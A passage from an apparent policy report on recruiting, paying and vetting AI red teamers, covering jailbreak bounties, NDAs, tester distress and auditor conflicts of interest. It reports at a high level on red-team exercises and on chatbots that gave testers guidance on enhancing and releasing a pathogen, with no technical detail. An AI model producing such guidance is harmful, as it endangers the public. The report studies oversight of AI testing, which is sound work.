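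AI interviews probably help less in screening the experienced specialists whom developers want as testers, because recruiters can already learn a lot from their records, such as a virologist's 20 years of publications. Aka and colleagues used past data from the platform to predict who would pass a final interview. They measured accuracy as how often the prediction ranked someone who passed above someone who failed, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding the AI interview raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest.

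AI interviews also change who stays in the applicant pool. Three-quarters of the applicants whom micro1 invited never completed one. Each extra year of experience raised the chance of dropping out by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, a small effect that adds up to about 3 or 4 points over a decade. Predicted ability made no clear difference. But Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which a recorded interview assessed by AI cut the number who continued by about half, and the best-qualified applicants were especially likely to drop out. That format had no live conversation, which may explain part of the difference.

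The evidence on women is also mixed. In the micro1 experiment, they dropped out slightly more often than men. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, an online experiment, found that participants were less willing to apply when a language model would evaluate them, and that the effect was stronger for women. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci earlier found that more women completed applications when they expected an AI to assess them, apparently because they feared bias from human evaluators.

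None of these experiments involved red teamers. A platform could test skill at attacking models more directly by giving applicants half an hour with a practice model and counting the safeguards they get past.

### Checking who does the work

A platform's contractors work from home, so the person doing the work might not be the one who passed the interview. A contractor might use a false name, share an account with a friend or paste in answers from a chatbot. A jailbreak works regardless of who found it, but an impostor who gives an opinion in place of a virologist can mislead the developer about its model.

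Mercor checks identity when a contractor accepts an offer. Mercor's *ID Verification* requires the contractor to photograph a government document and record a short selfie video, usually again for each new offer. During the project, software records working time and takes several screenshots an hour, according to Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct*. Mercor also reviews work for impersonation, shared accounts and undisclosed use of AI, and can withhold pay or suspend people. Since July 17, 2026, it has blocked anyone signing in through a VPN, which hides a user's location, with no individual exceptions. This may put off some security specialists, who have professional reasons to use one.

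These rules show which kinds of fraud Mercor considers worth looking for, but not how often they happen or how many cases the checks miss. The 21% figure from micro1 concerns real people who exaggerated, so it is not a rate of false identities.

Mercor's documents differ on when its background check happens and what it covers. The pool listings place the check before a person joins, while the background check policy places it after a match or during onboarding. Under that policy, the check covers criminal records, lawsuits, sanctions lists and news reports, but the identity guide describes a check of employment and education. Confirming education matters most for expert red-teaming, because a criminal record check doesn't show whether someone has been trained in a field such as chemistry. A client would need to ask Mercor whether anyone contacted the university.

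These checks leave platforms holding sensitive records, and in March 2026 Mercor suffered a large data breach. Hausfeld, a law firm involved in the litigation, summarises one complaint in *Mercor Data Breach*. The complaint alleges that intruders took about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. The exposed material also allegedly included screenshots of workers' computers, according to Bindley's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (2026). teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor acknowledged the exposure of client information. The company denies the plaintiffs' claims about how it monitored contractors and used their data. By late April it faced at least seven class actions,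 according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

For red teaming, the screenshots are the most worrying part. If monitoring software captures the screen while a tester is extracting a dangerous answer from a model, it makes another copy of that answer. Monitoring can therefore deter contractors from leaking material but also give intruders another place to steal it from. Stolen identity documents and interview videos might also help an impostor pass the next platform's checks.

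### How platforms remove weak workers

Selection continues after hiring, because platforms decide whom to keep and whom to invite again. Mercor's *Project Offboarding* lists late and substandard work among the grounds for removal, and under the company's referral rules, it is unlikely to rehire someone it has removed. *Project Offboarding* from Turing, a competitor, states that leaving a project affects a person's standing only if the reason was performance or integrity.

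iMerit, which hires specialists it calls Scholars, is stricter at the start and more lenient later. It removes anyone who refuses a background check, according to iMerit's *Background Check*. Yet iMerit's *Project Release and Termination* explains that people who leave a project over their performance may still work on others. HumanSignal measures contractors against quality thresholds and lets them appeal.

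Reviewers can judge ordinary labelling fairly easily by comparing a contractor's answer with a reference answer. Red teaming is harder to judge, because a tester who finds nothing for a fortnight may be weak or may be testing a strong safeguard. A platform that applied its usual standards might therefore remove testers working on the hardest targets and keep those who regularly find minor faults.

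Ratings for conduct could have a similar effect. iMerit's *Performance and Scholar Ratings* includes availability, professionalism and positive interactions with the team. These are reasonable criteria, but a tester who insists that the instructions overlook a serious risk may seem difficult to a project manager with a deadline. Ren and colleagues found that resistance and inertia within organizations hinder effective red teaming, though they didn't study platform ratings.

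### What developers gain and what outsiders lose

Platforms are most useful when a developer needs an unusual specialist quickly. Mercor's clients can search for "Patent lawyers in Brazil", whereas OpenAI stopped taking applications to its own network in 2023. Platforms can also reach people whom a safety team would not otherwise meet. Mercor asks applicants to its pools for professional experience and clear writing, but not for the passion for AI safety that OpenAI wanted in its network, so it may attract more chemists who have no strong views about AI and just want extra work.

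Outsourcing makes the testers harder to trace. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about outsourced work in general, especially when companies divide it into small pieces among people in many countries. Confidentiality rules stop contractors from telling anyone which model they tested, and developers volunteer little about this kind of labour. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which assesses disclosures about the o3 and o4-mini models, gives OpenAI zero for disclosing who supplied its human-made training data, what instructions they received, and how and where they worked. Those scores concern training data, and a developer could be more open about its red teamers.

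Developers could easily disclose more about who tests their models, because platforms already keep the necessary records. A developer could ask its platform how many contractors tested a model, which fields and countries they came from, and how many hours each group worked, then publish the totals in the system card. OpenAI published some similar totals for GPT-4o without access to a platform's database.

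## Who agrees to take part: pay, secrecy and motive

A developer or platform can offer red-teaming work, but the specialist still has to accept it. One way to picture the decision is to add up what a person would gain by accepting and what it would cost them. For a project of $h$ hours at an hourly rate of $w$, a person joins if

$$hw + A + M > hv + S + D.$$

On the left, $hw$ is the pay, $A$ is what early access to the model is worth to them, and $M$ is what they would give up to help make AI safer. On the right, $v$ is the value of an hour of their time, so $hv$ is roughly what they could have earned elsewhere. $S$ is the burden of keeping the work secret, and $D$ is the burden of any distress. The inequality helps show whom an offer will attract, although people don't do this calculation before answering a recruitment email, and distress is hard to value in money.

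Suppose a developer offers two biologists $100 an hour for ten hours of work. One is a postdoc whose time is worth $40 an hour, and the other is a consultant whose time is worth $300 an hour. The postdoc would earn $1,000 for time worth $400, and would benefit unless they would want more than $600 to put up with the secrecy and distress. The consultant would earn $1,000 for time worth $3,000, so they would need other reasons to join that are worth $2,000 to them, and more if the secrecy or distress is a burden.

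Postdocs with many different views about AI could find this offer worth accepting, but consultants will accept only if they have a strong reason other than pay. They may be very worried about AI or want an early look at the model, which can itself be a commercial stake. A developer that asks its senior testers how dangerous a model is may therefore be asking people who care more about the question than most of their peers.

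Longer projects make this worse. At 40 hours, the consultant would be $8,000 short, and people's belief in the mission probably doesn't grow with the hours. Paying $200 an hour for the original ten hours would halve the shortfall to $1,000. The example exaggerates the loss for some senior people, since a salaried professor who tests a model in the evening gives up leisure rather than a client's fee.

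### Hourly pay

Murgia (2023) interviewed GPT-4 testers for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*. Most earned about $100 an hour. Each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, which comes to $1,000 to $4,000 at that rate.

Murgia names 14 testers, 12 of whom worked at universities, research institutes or nonprofits. The other two were a lawyer in Nairobi and a co-founder of a video-editing startup. The inequality would predict mostly people on academic or nonprofit salaries, because they rarely give up a fee to test in their spare hours. But OpenAI chose whom to approach, and these 14 were also willing to talk to a journalist, so we can't tell from the list whether consultants turned the work down.

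In the call for its expert network later that year, OpenAI promised to pay members for time spent on projects but gave no rate. Labelling platforms are more open about pay. Mercor advertised for red teamers in the US, UK and Canada at $111 an hour in *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026). Its advertisement *AI Safety Red Teamer* required at least five years' professional experience, and another, which a Canadian job site filed under *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026), required English and Swedish. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms' advertised rates.

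| Route | Pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 red team | About $100 an hour | 2022 | Murgia |
| OpenAI's expert network | Paid, but no published rate | 2023 | OpenAI |
| Mercor, red teamers in the US, UK and Canada | $50 to $111 an hour | March 2026 | Mercor |
| Mercor, red teamers with five years' experience | $70 to $84 an hour | 2026 | Mercor |
| Mercor, English and Swedish speakers | $48 to $62 an hour | August 2026 | Mercor |
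| Red-teaming roles open to US residents, across platforms | Median of $90 an hour | November to December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Since July 2026 | OpenAI |

Rates vary widely by platform around the $90 median. According to AITraining.jobs, the median advertised rate for red-teaming and AI safety work was $50 at Mercor, $63 at Alignerr, $95 at Handshake AI and $150 at AfterQuery. Contractors may earn less than advertised. Even AfterQuery's median is only half the consultant's $300 rate.

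Red teaming also competes with other jobs on the same platforms. Mercor's *informatics security consultant* (2026) offered network defense engineers $85 to $140 an hour to build test environments for AI. A security specialist who cared only about money would probably take that job over most of Mercor's red-teaming work. Doctors can earn even more. Dagens PS' *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for them to test and correct models. One doctor said the hourly rate matched his medical pay, so he would need few other reasons to join.

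Some experienced people will work for less because they have lost their jobs. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes a journalist who had covered cars for more than 20 years before his employer laid him off in 2024. He spent months applying for full-time jobs without success and found freelance work inconsistent. For people in that position, an hour of Mercor work may replace an hour without pay. A platform can therefore attract experienced specialists at modest rates, but they will tend to be people who are short of work.

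Platforms may also offer women less. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* cites figures from Deel, a payroll company, showing that median pay for people who train AI systems in the US was $50 an hour for men and $30 for women. The figures cover everything from basic labelling to expert feedback, so the gap may exist because men and women do different jobs. If platforms do offer women less for the same work, women will need stronger reasons besides pay to accept.

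### How a prize changes who joins

Some platform jobs pay by the task. Mercor's *information security analyst* (2026) offered cybersecurity experts $1,750 to $2,150 for each completed task evaluating a model's work. At $2,000 a task, finishing in 10 hours works out to $200 an hour, and finishing in 40 works out to $50. This favors fast workers, but everyone who completes a task can expect some pay.

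OpenAI's biology bounty promises payment only for a universal jailbreak. In July 2026, OpenAI raised that reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It may also give smaller awards for partial successes, at its discretion.

A tester with a 2% chance of winning $50,000 will earn $1,000 on average, the same as for ten hours of work at $100 an hour. If the attempt takes 50 hours and the chance is still 2%, the average is only $20 an hour. About 98 out of 100 such testers would get nothing. Spending longer usually improves the odds, but a tester can't know beforehand by how much.

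To break even on ten hours of work, the postdoc needs a 0.8% chance of winning and the consultant needs 6%. With the old prize of $25,000, they would have needed 1.6% and 12%, so doubling the prize makes the bounty worthwhile for people half as likely to win. It does little to attract a virologist who has no idea how to get past a safeguard, because that person's chance of winning is close to zero. A program could instead pay that virologist an hourly wage to judge the model's answers.

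A prize attracts testers who think they have a good chance of winning it, because they are confident (sometimes overconfident) in their skill or because they suspect the safeguard is weak. Someone who thinks the safeguard is strong has little reason to enter, although a developer could pay them by the hour to check. A prize also makes it easy to give up, which may partly explain why 55% of the people Anthropic invited to its 2024 bounty never became active.

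People who look for flaws in ordinary software face a similar gamble. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, interviewed 24 bug-bounty hunters. Three who specialized in severe flaws cared more about large rewards for those flaws than about rewards for lesser ones. Three others focused on the rewards for minor and moderate flaws because they doubted they would find a severe one. A bounty that guarantees a reward only for a universal jailbreak would probably appeal to the specialists and put off the others. Seven interviewees thought payment should reflect effort as well as results.

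### What secrecy costs a tester

David Relman is a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), he described testing an unreleased chatbot for an AI company in the summer of 2025. The chatbot told him how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to known treatments and how to release it in a public transit system.

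Relman would not say which chatbot it was, citing a confidentiality agreement with the company. He also asked the newspaper to withhold the name of the pathogen because he feared inspiring an attack. He said the company had added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. Without the company's name, other experts can't check whether he was right, and customers can't tell whether they use the product.

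OpenAI told applicants to its red-teaming network that membership would not stop them from publishing their research, but that their work for the network would be under an NDA and could remain confidential indefinitely. A virologist can therefore keep publishing papers about viruses, but may be unable to write about a model's output during a test. People admitted to OpenAI's biology bounty also sign an NDA.

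Testers can sometimes speak more freely after a model's release. A month after OpenAI launched GPT-4, more than a dozen of its testers spoke to Murgia. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, said he had used the model to suggest a new nerve agent, and a lawyer criticized its replies about particular groups of people.

Indefinite secrecy is a serious drawback for academics, who get jobs and grants largely for what they publish. A postdoc who discovers something important about a model but can't publish it has little to show the next hiring committee. The ten-hour job in the earlier example left the postdoc $600 better off before counting secrecy and distress, so they should refuse it if they value the chance of a paper at more than $600. Losing a paper matters less to a tenured professor. Secrecy may therefore discourage the junior researchers whom the pay would otherwise attract,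 especially if the developer also wants to approve anything they publish.

Secrecy also makes recruitment hard to study. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) write that NDAs often make red teaming opaque, and they raise the selection of red teamers as a research question. Their co-authors include Lama Ahmad, who led OpenAI's red-teaming work, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, so the complaint about opacity comes partly from inside the industry.

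Scientists can have reasons to keep quiet even without an NDA. The New York Times spoke to a scientist who had used Google's Deep Research to obtain 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus. He asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisal. The article doesn't describe him as a paid tester, but a biologist with the same fear might turn down a testing job if a system card would name the testers.

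### Belief in the mission

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had warned about the dangers of synthetic biology for years before he consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He told The New York Times that companies can't fix a danger if no expert warns them about it. He is a senior specialist with a strong reason to take part besides pay. Relman had also worked on biological threats before testing chatbots, and both men came away from the tests alarmed.

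Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagreed with them, saying that the chats the newspaper had seen did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, but he worried about what experienced people might do with AI. Two testers in a newspaper article are not enough to show that people with Esvelt's views accept testing work more often than people with Palacios's. Reporters looking for a story about biological weapons also have less reason to quote a tester who found nothing worrying.

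Some recruiters appeal to people's wish to do good. Trajectory Labs' *AI Red Teamer* appeared on a job board for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. People in the movement often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The listing describes the job as a way to have a direct impact on an important cause and to build skills. It asks for at least 30 hours a week, which would rule out most people with a full-time job.

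Interviews suggest that curiosity and technical interest matter too. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked people who study red teaming what had drawn them to it. A common answer was that they had seen users get around safeguards and share the conversations online. Others wanted to fill technical gaps or make models safer, and some were responding to their organizations' priorities. Pay is not among the four kinds of motive the paper lists, but the interviewees were asked why they chose a research subject rather than why they took a job as a contractor.

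Many people attacked models before there was much paid work doing so. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on 28 interviews with people who deliberately made language models produce harmful or unwanted output, at a time when formal red teams barely existed. Whenever a large technology company released a new model, someone would publicly expose its failures within hours. Some people will evidently do this work without pay. But a developer can't rely on unpaid interest to get an unreleased model tested or to recruit a virologist who doesn't enjoy jailbreaking.

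### What bug hunters want, and who they are

The bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues studied are the nearest group to AI red-teamers for which there are detailed figures on both motives and backgrounds. In a 2019 survey, 56 hunters listed what affected their decisions to take part. The researchers condensed the answers into 54 factors and asked 159 hunters to rate the importance of each on a seven-point scale. They recruited for this second survey by messaging 586 hunters who had publicly reported a bug in the first half of 2020 and by advertising online.

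From the ratings, the researchers estimated a worth $\pi$ for each factor. The probability that a hunter prefers factor $j$ to factor $k$ is then

$$\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_j + \pi_k}.$$

Money had the highest worth among the benefits of bug hunting, at 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. Improving security for other people scored 0.062. Under the model, a hunter therefore has a 75% chance of preferring money to helping others, but only a 53% chance of preferring it to learning. Hunters rated reputation as one of the least important benefits. Eight of the 24 people interviewed said that other motives mattered more than money.

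NDAs and other limits on disclosure ranked low among the challenges. Their worth was 0.041, compared with 0.130 for slow or missing replies from the companies that run bounties. This may be because few hunters need to publish papers, as only 19 of the 159 had a master's, doctoral or professional degree. But secrecy also limits what hunters can learn from each other. Eighteen of the 24 interviewees mentioned studying bug reports that other hunters had made public. A private AI bounty in which everyone signs an NDA removes much of that opportunity, and learning is the benefit hunters value most after money.

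Of the 159 hunters, 147 were men and two were women. Most (124) were between 18 and 29, and only three were 40 or older. The largest group, 64, lived in South Asia, followed by 23 in Europe, 22 in North America, 18 in the Middle East and 14 in Southeast Asia. Men also made up 90% to 96% of respondents in surveys by the two biggest bounty platforms. The 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed in China had an average age of 26, and only two were women.

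Murgia describes the GPT-4 testers, by contrast, as a mix of academics, teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers, mostly in the US and Europe. A developer that replaced its expert network with a bounty might therefore gain more young people from South Asia and lose older professionals and women. An AI bounty could attract different people from a software bounty, though, especially if it requires knowledge of biology.

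The survey also doesn't show why people refuse. Akgul and colleagues recruited people who were already hunting bugs, so they heard little from anyone who had considered it and decided against it. If NDAs or irregular income kept those people away, the survey would understate the importance of both problems.

### Distress

Relman was so shaken by the chatbot's plan that he went for a walk to clear his head. He told The New York Times that the chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red teamers with content moderators and emergency workers, who can develop lasting psychological symptoms after repeated exposure to disturbing material. Red teamers also have to draw out the harmful material themselves. According to the paper, little research exists on how this affects them, so the comparison suggests a risk but doesn't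 show how common the harm is.

Contract work can leave testers with less support. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) finds that in professions with similar labor, insecure contracts, limited healthcare benefits and a lack of open discussion make it harder to protect workers. It suggests that NDAs may be one reason for the lack of discussion. An NDA can also keep a tester from talking to friends about distressing work. Mercor's red teamers are independent contractors, and volunteers have only the support that organizers provide.

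*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, an experiment in South Korea, measured these effects in students and graduates of regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. Participants tried to get language models to express that prejudice. They experienced stress and came to think more negatively about their group, but they also felt more in control and took pride in protecting others like them. The task can therefore both discourage people from continuing and motivate them to continue.

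This study's recruitment would have filtered out some of the most vulnerable people. The advertisement warned that the material might be offensive, and 117 people volunteered. The researchers excluded seven who reported symptoms associated with trauma, gave them information about counselling, and chose 20 participants from the rest. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. A developer that copied these precautions would protect people from harm, but its testers would be those who could best tolerate the material. They might rate it as less harmful than the people who stayed away would.

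## Conflicts of interest among paid testers

Specialists may test a model for pay, for early access or because they have strong views about AI, and any of these motives can also affect what they report. A conflict of interest can bias a report without anyone lying. Suppose a house buyer hires an inspector who gets most of her customers through one estate agent. If she lists many faults, the agent could lose the sale and stop recommending her. She might therefore spend ten minutes less in the loft, or write "some signs of moisture" instead of "damp".

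The harm a conflict of interest can do depends on the task. Testers have little reason to invent a jailbreak, because the developer's staff can rerun the prompt to check it, but a tester with a conflict can still stop looking early or withhold a jailbreak. In expert probing, specialists give opinions that staff can't check this way, so a conflict can bias a rating in either direction without leaving a trace.

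### How a stake could change a finding

The most common conflict of interest is probably the hope of further work, since OpenAI and Anthropic both tend to invite people they already know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that outside assessors may avoid unwelcome findings because their access to future models depends on staying on good terms with the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes the same pressure and cites earlier research on how it can compromise findings even without censorship. Both papers are about organizations, but individual testers who rely on invitations are in much the same position.

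The hope of being invited back can push testers to report more or less, depending on what they think the developer wants. Just before a launch, a tester may suspect that the developer would welcome good news, and so report fewer faults. In a bounty, testers get invited back by finding something, so the same hope encourages them to report more, including trivial faults.

A tester who owns shares in the developer profits if the model sells well, and so has a reason to play down a danger that might delay the launch. But shareholders also lose money if the model causes a disaster, so they might report a fault candidly in private and object only to publishing it. A tester who wants a job at the developer has a reason to impress its staff with a clever attack and to avoid embarrassing them in public.

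A tester who also works for a rival developer might exaggerate a fault to delay a model's launch, or tell the rival about the model. In small fields this overlap is hard to avoid. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer, consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Working for two competitors may give a tester less reason to favor either, but Brundage and colleagues note that companies may worry about information passing between them through a shared auditor.

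Testers also benefit from early access itself, a problem that Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners". One GPT-4 tester had co-founded a video-editing startup, and a founder in that position could plan a product around a model that other companies hadn't seen.

Early access could change findings too. A researcher who hopes to write a paper about a model's coding ability may spend her paid hours on code and neglect the subject she was supposed to test. A founder whose product relies on a particular ability may not want to report that the ability is dangerous, in case the developer removes it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest remedies for other risks of red teaming, such as mental health support for testers, but say only that this risk needs addressing.

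Some specialists have built their careers on arguing that a particular danger is large or small. A biologist who has warned about engineered viruses for years will look far-sighted if a chatbot turns out to be dangerous, and may find it easier to win grants. A biologist who has dismissed those warnings has the opposite stake. Both may be sincere. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that evaluators can be neutral and still have views about AI, as long as those views don't settle the findings in advance. They warn that bias can influence what even well-meaning experts notice and which evidence they pursue.

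Kalkar and colleagues cite an analysis by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who say that many evaluators share social circles with AI company staff and have similar ideas about the risks of AI. A tester with friends at a company may be reluctant to criticize it. Testers who share the staff's ideas may also be more alarmed about the risks that the staff already worry about, and less likely to notice others.

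These stakes can bias testers in different directions, but the biases won't necessarily cancel out, because a developer could easily assemble a panel in which nearly everyone hopes for more work and nobody has a client that competes with the developer.

### OpenAI's "No conflicts of interest"

When OpenAI recruited for its red-teaming network in 2023, it listed "No conflicts of interest" among its criteria without defining the term. Suppose a chemist applied. Her pension is in a stock index fund, and her husband works at Google and owns some of its shares. She advises a startup that uses ChatGPT to look for new drugs, and she has a grant to study whether AI could help people make chemical weapons. Any of these could count as a conflict. OpenAI didn't explain in its call which would rule her out, whether disclosing them would be enough, or whether anyone would ask again before inviting her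 to a project two years later.

OpenAI may not have meant the criterion strictly. It introduced the list as "some criteria we are looking for" and told applicants that membership wouldn't stop them from pursuing other opportunities. A year later, Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, described red teamers as often having research interests or other stakes outside the work, which suggests that the company hadn't turned away everyone with a stake.

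A strict reading of conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many good candidates. According to Brundage and colleagues, many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Other people own shares indirectly, through index funds, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs at short notice. Brundage and colleagues also estimate that specialist nonprofits and government-backed institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models.

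Excluding testers with conflicts of interest would remove more people from some fields than from others. OpenAI could probably find plenty of linguists and teachers with no stake in AI. People who understand both pathogens and language models are scarcer, and many of them probably have a grant, an advisory role or a company connected with the subject. If OpenAI excluded everyone with such ties, its panel would be mostly people new to the subject.

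A developer could instead decide which conflicts of interest matter for which tasks. The chemist's work for the startup is a weak reason to stop her from attacking a safeguard, because OpenAI's staff can check any jailbreak she finds. It is a better reason to keep her off a panel that judges whether the model is safe to release, because the startup would benefit from the release.

### The contract terms OpenAI published

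In November 2025, OpenAI described how it works with third-party assessors and published excerpts from its contracts with them. It offers all of them direct payment, help with the cost of using its models, or both, though some decline. No payment depends on the results of the assessment. Assessors sign NDAs, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

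Paying testers the same fee whatever they find removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, a bonus for doing so, but they may still hope for another contract. Suppose a specialist earns $1,000 per project and expects OpenAI to consider her for five more. If a harsh report would cut her chance of getting each one from 80% to 50%, she would lose an average of $300 per project, or $1,500 in total, which is more than her fee for the current project. This can affect her report even if OpenAI never penalizes anyone, as long as she suspects that it might.

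The excerpts also limit what assessors can gain from early access. One lets assessors use their work for research, education and academic publication, but not commercially. This partly addresses "picking early winners", because a company can't sell what it discovers during a test. Academics still get a head start, though, and founders who take part still learn what the next model will be able to do.

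Prior approval protects confidential information and can catch mistakes. It also lets a company with an interest in good publicity decide what its assessors may publish. In one excerpt, confidential information includes anything an assessor discovers using a model that has not been released by the proposed publication date. The restriction is therefore strictest before a launch, when a warning would be most useful to the public.

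Another excerpt is more permissive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and it doesn't cover findings from noncommercial research on the publicly released version of a model. A researcher with that contract could apparently repeat a test after launch and publish the new results without OpenAI's permission.

METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published assessments after OpenAI reviewed them, so requiring approval does not block all publication. But readers can't tell from the published reports what OpenAI refused to approve, or what assessors left out because they expected a refusal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes a weaker power for developers that host evaluators in their offices. The developer would see each report before publication and could remove narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluators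 would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the removed material affects the conclusions.

| Stake | How it could change a finding | What OpenAI's published terms do |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus for a favorable result | Understates danger | Forbid it |
| Hope of more work | Softens criticism, or pads a bounty report | Leave it in place |
| Shares in the developer, or hope of a job there | Softens criticism, especially in public | Don't mention it |
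| Work for a rival | Overstates faults, or leaks information | Forbid leaks, but can't prevent exaggeration |
| Business gain from early access | Diverts testing, or hides a useful but dangerous ability | Forbid commercial use |
| Research gain from early access | Diverts testing towards publishable subjects | Allow it, subject to approval |
| A career tied to the size of the danger | Raises or lowers ratings | Don't mention it |

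OpenAI wrote these terms mainly for organizations. Two of the contract excerpts call the assessor a "Supplier", and the company says some assessors decline payment because of their "organizational philosophy". However, OpenAI counts expert probing as a form of third-party assessment, so its promise about payment may also cover the individual specialists on its biology panels. Its biology bounty, by contrast, makes payment depend on the result.

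Evidence about how conflicts of interest affect individual testers is mostly anecdotal. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, publicly criticized the safeguards on a chatbot he had tested, so working for a developer evidently doesn't make every tester lenient.

Forum AI, which supplies expert evaluators, argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that well-known experts are harder to pressure because they have spent decades building reputations they want to keep. The company is promoting its own service, but the argument is plausible for pressure from a client. It is less convincing when the conflict comes from an expert's own career, since someone famous for predicting disaster may protect that reputation by predicting it again. It also doesn't apply to platform contractors and bounty hunters whose names the public never learns.

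### Rules proposed and adopted in 2025 and 2026

Several evaluation organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Adan and colleagues summarize its standard, AEF-1, as setting minimum conditions for an outside evaluation on access to the model, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their payment must not depend on the results. Kalkar and colleagues add that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it.

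The rule on shares is much clearer than OpenAI's criterion. The chemist's husband owns Google shares, so she couldn't evaluate a Google model, but she could evaluate an OpenAI model. Her index fund would presumably not count as direct ownership. The rule doesn't settle whether her startup or her grant should exclude her, though she might have to disclose them.

AEF-1 is a standard for third-party evaluations, so it should cover employees of evaluation organizations that follow it. It would probably not cover a virologist whom OpenAI recruits directly for a few hours of testing, unless OpenAI put the same rule in her contract.

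Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules on share ownership for lead auditors than for others on the audit. Lead auditors should own no shares directly in the company they audit and should disclose indirect holdings. Others may own shares but should disclose them. A former employee who can't yet sell her shares could then carry out one narrow technical test under someone else's direction.

One objection is that a lead auditor with no shares could act as a front for a helper who owns some and does all the work. Brundage and colleagues reply that people could use a front to get around any conflict rule, and they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. They also recommend public registers of auditors' financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditing.

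Audit firms should also avoid depending too heavily on one client. In other professions the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors may need a higher one because there are so few large developers. Many individuals would exceed any such limit. A contractor who gets all her work through one platform, on projects for one developer, depends on that developer for all her income.

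The disclosure rule would apply to everyone involved in an audit, including specialists who work for an auditor, but not to specialists a developer hires for its own red teaming. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* worked for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. These organizations would benefit from more demand for audits, but the proposed rules would also restrict them.

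Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessor organizations are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move away from this dependence, and mention insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy as possible sources of funding. They don't choose among these options because there is little evidence about how well they work.

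Kalkar and colleagues propose rules for independent verification organizations, which are licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. The law would make AI companies pay fees into a shared fund. A separate administrator would select qualified evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would have a say in running the fund. Evaluators also couldn't sell advice on fixing the faults they found. The organizations could include one-person consultancies, so the rules might apply to some people who work alone. Kalkar and colleagues offer no test for political and ideological conflicts and call for more research on them.

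Kalkar and colleagues summarize the laws that some American states have passed on the subject. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit by auditors who are financially independent of them. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A biologist who spends ten hours probing a model for its developer is unlikely to count as an auditor under these laws.

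OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) lists details that evaluation reports should give, such as the claim under test, the tools the model had and the checks for cheating. The list doesn't include who paid the evaluators or what stakes they had in the result.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experiment on the effects of who chooses and pays an assessor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting factories have to hire an environmental auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its license for an inaccurate report. Even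 so, auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which for most factories was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different auditing system for two years. All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly assigned about half to the new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

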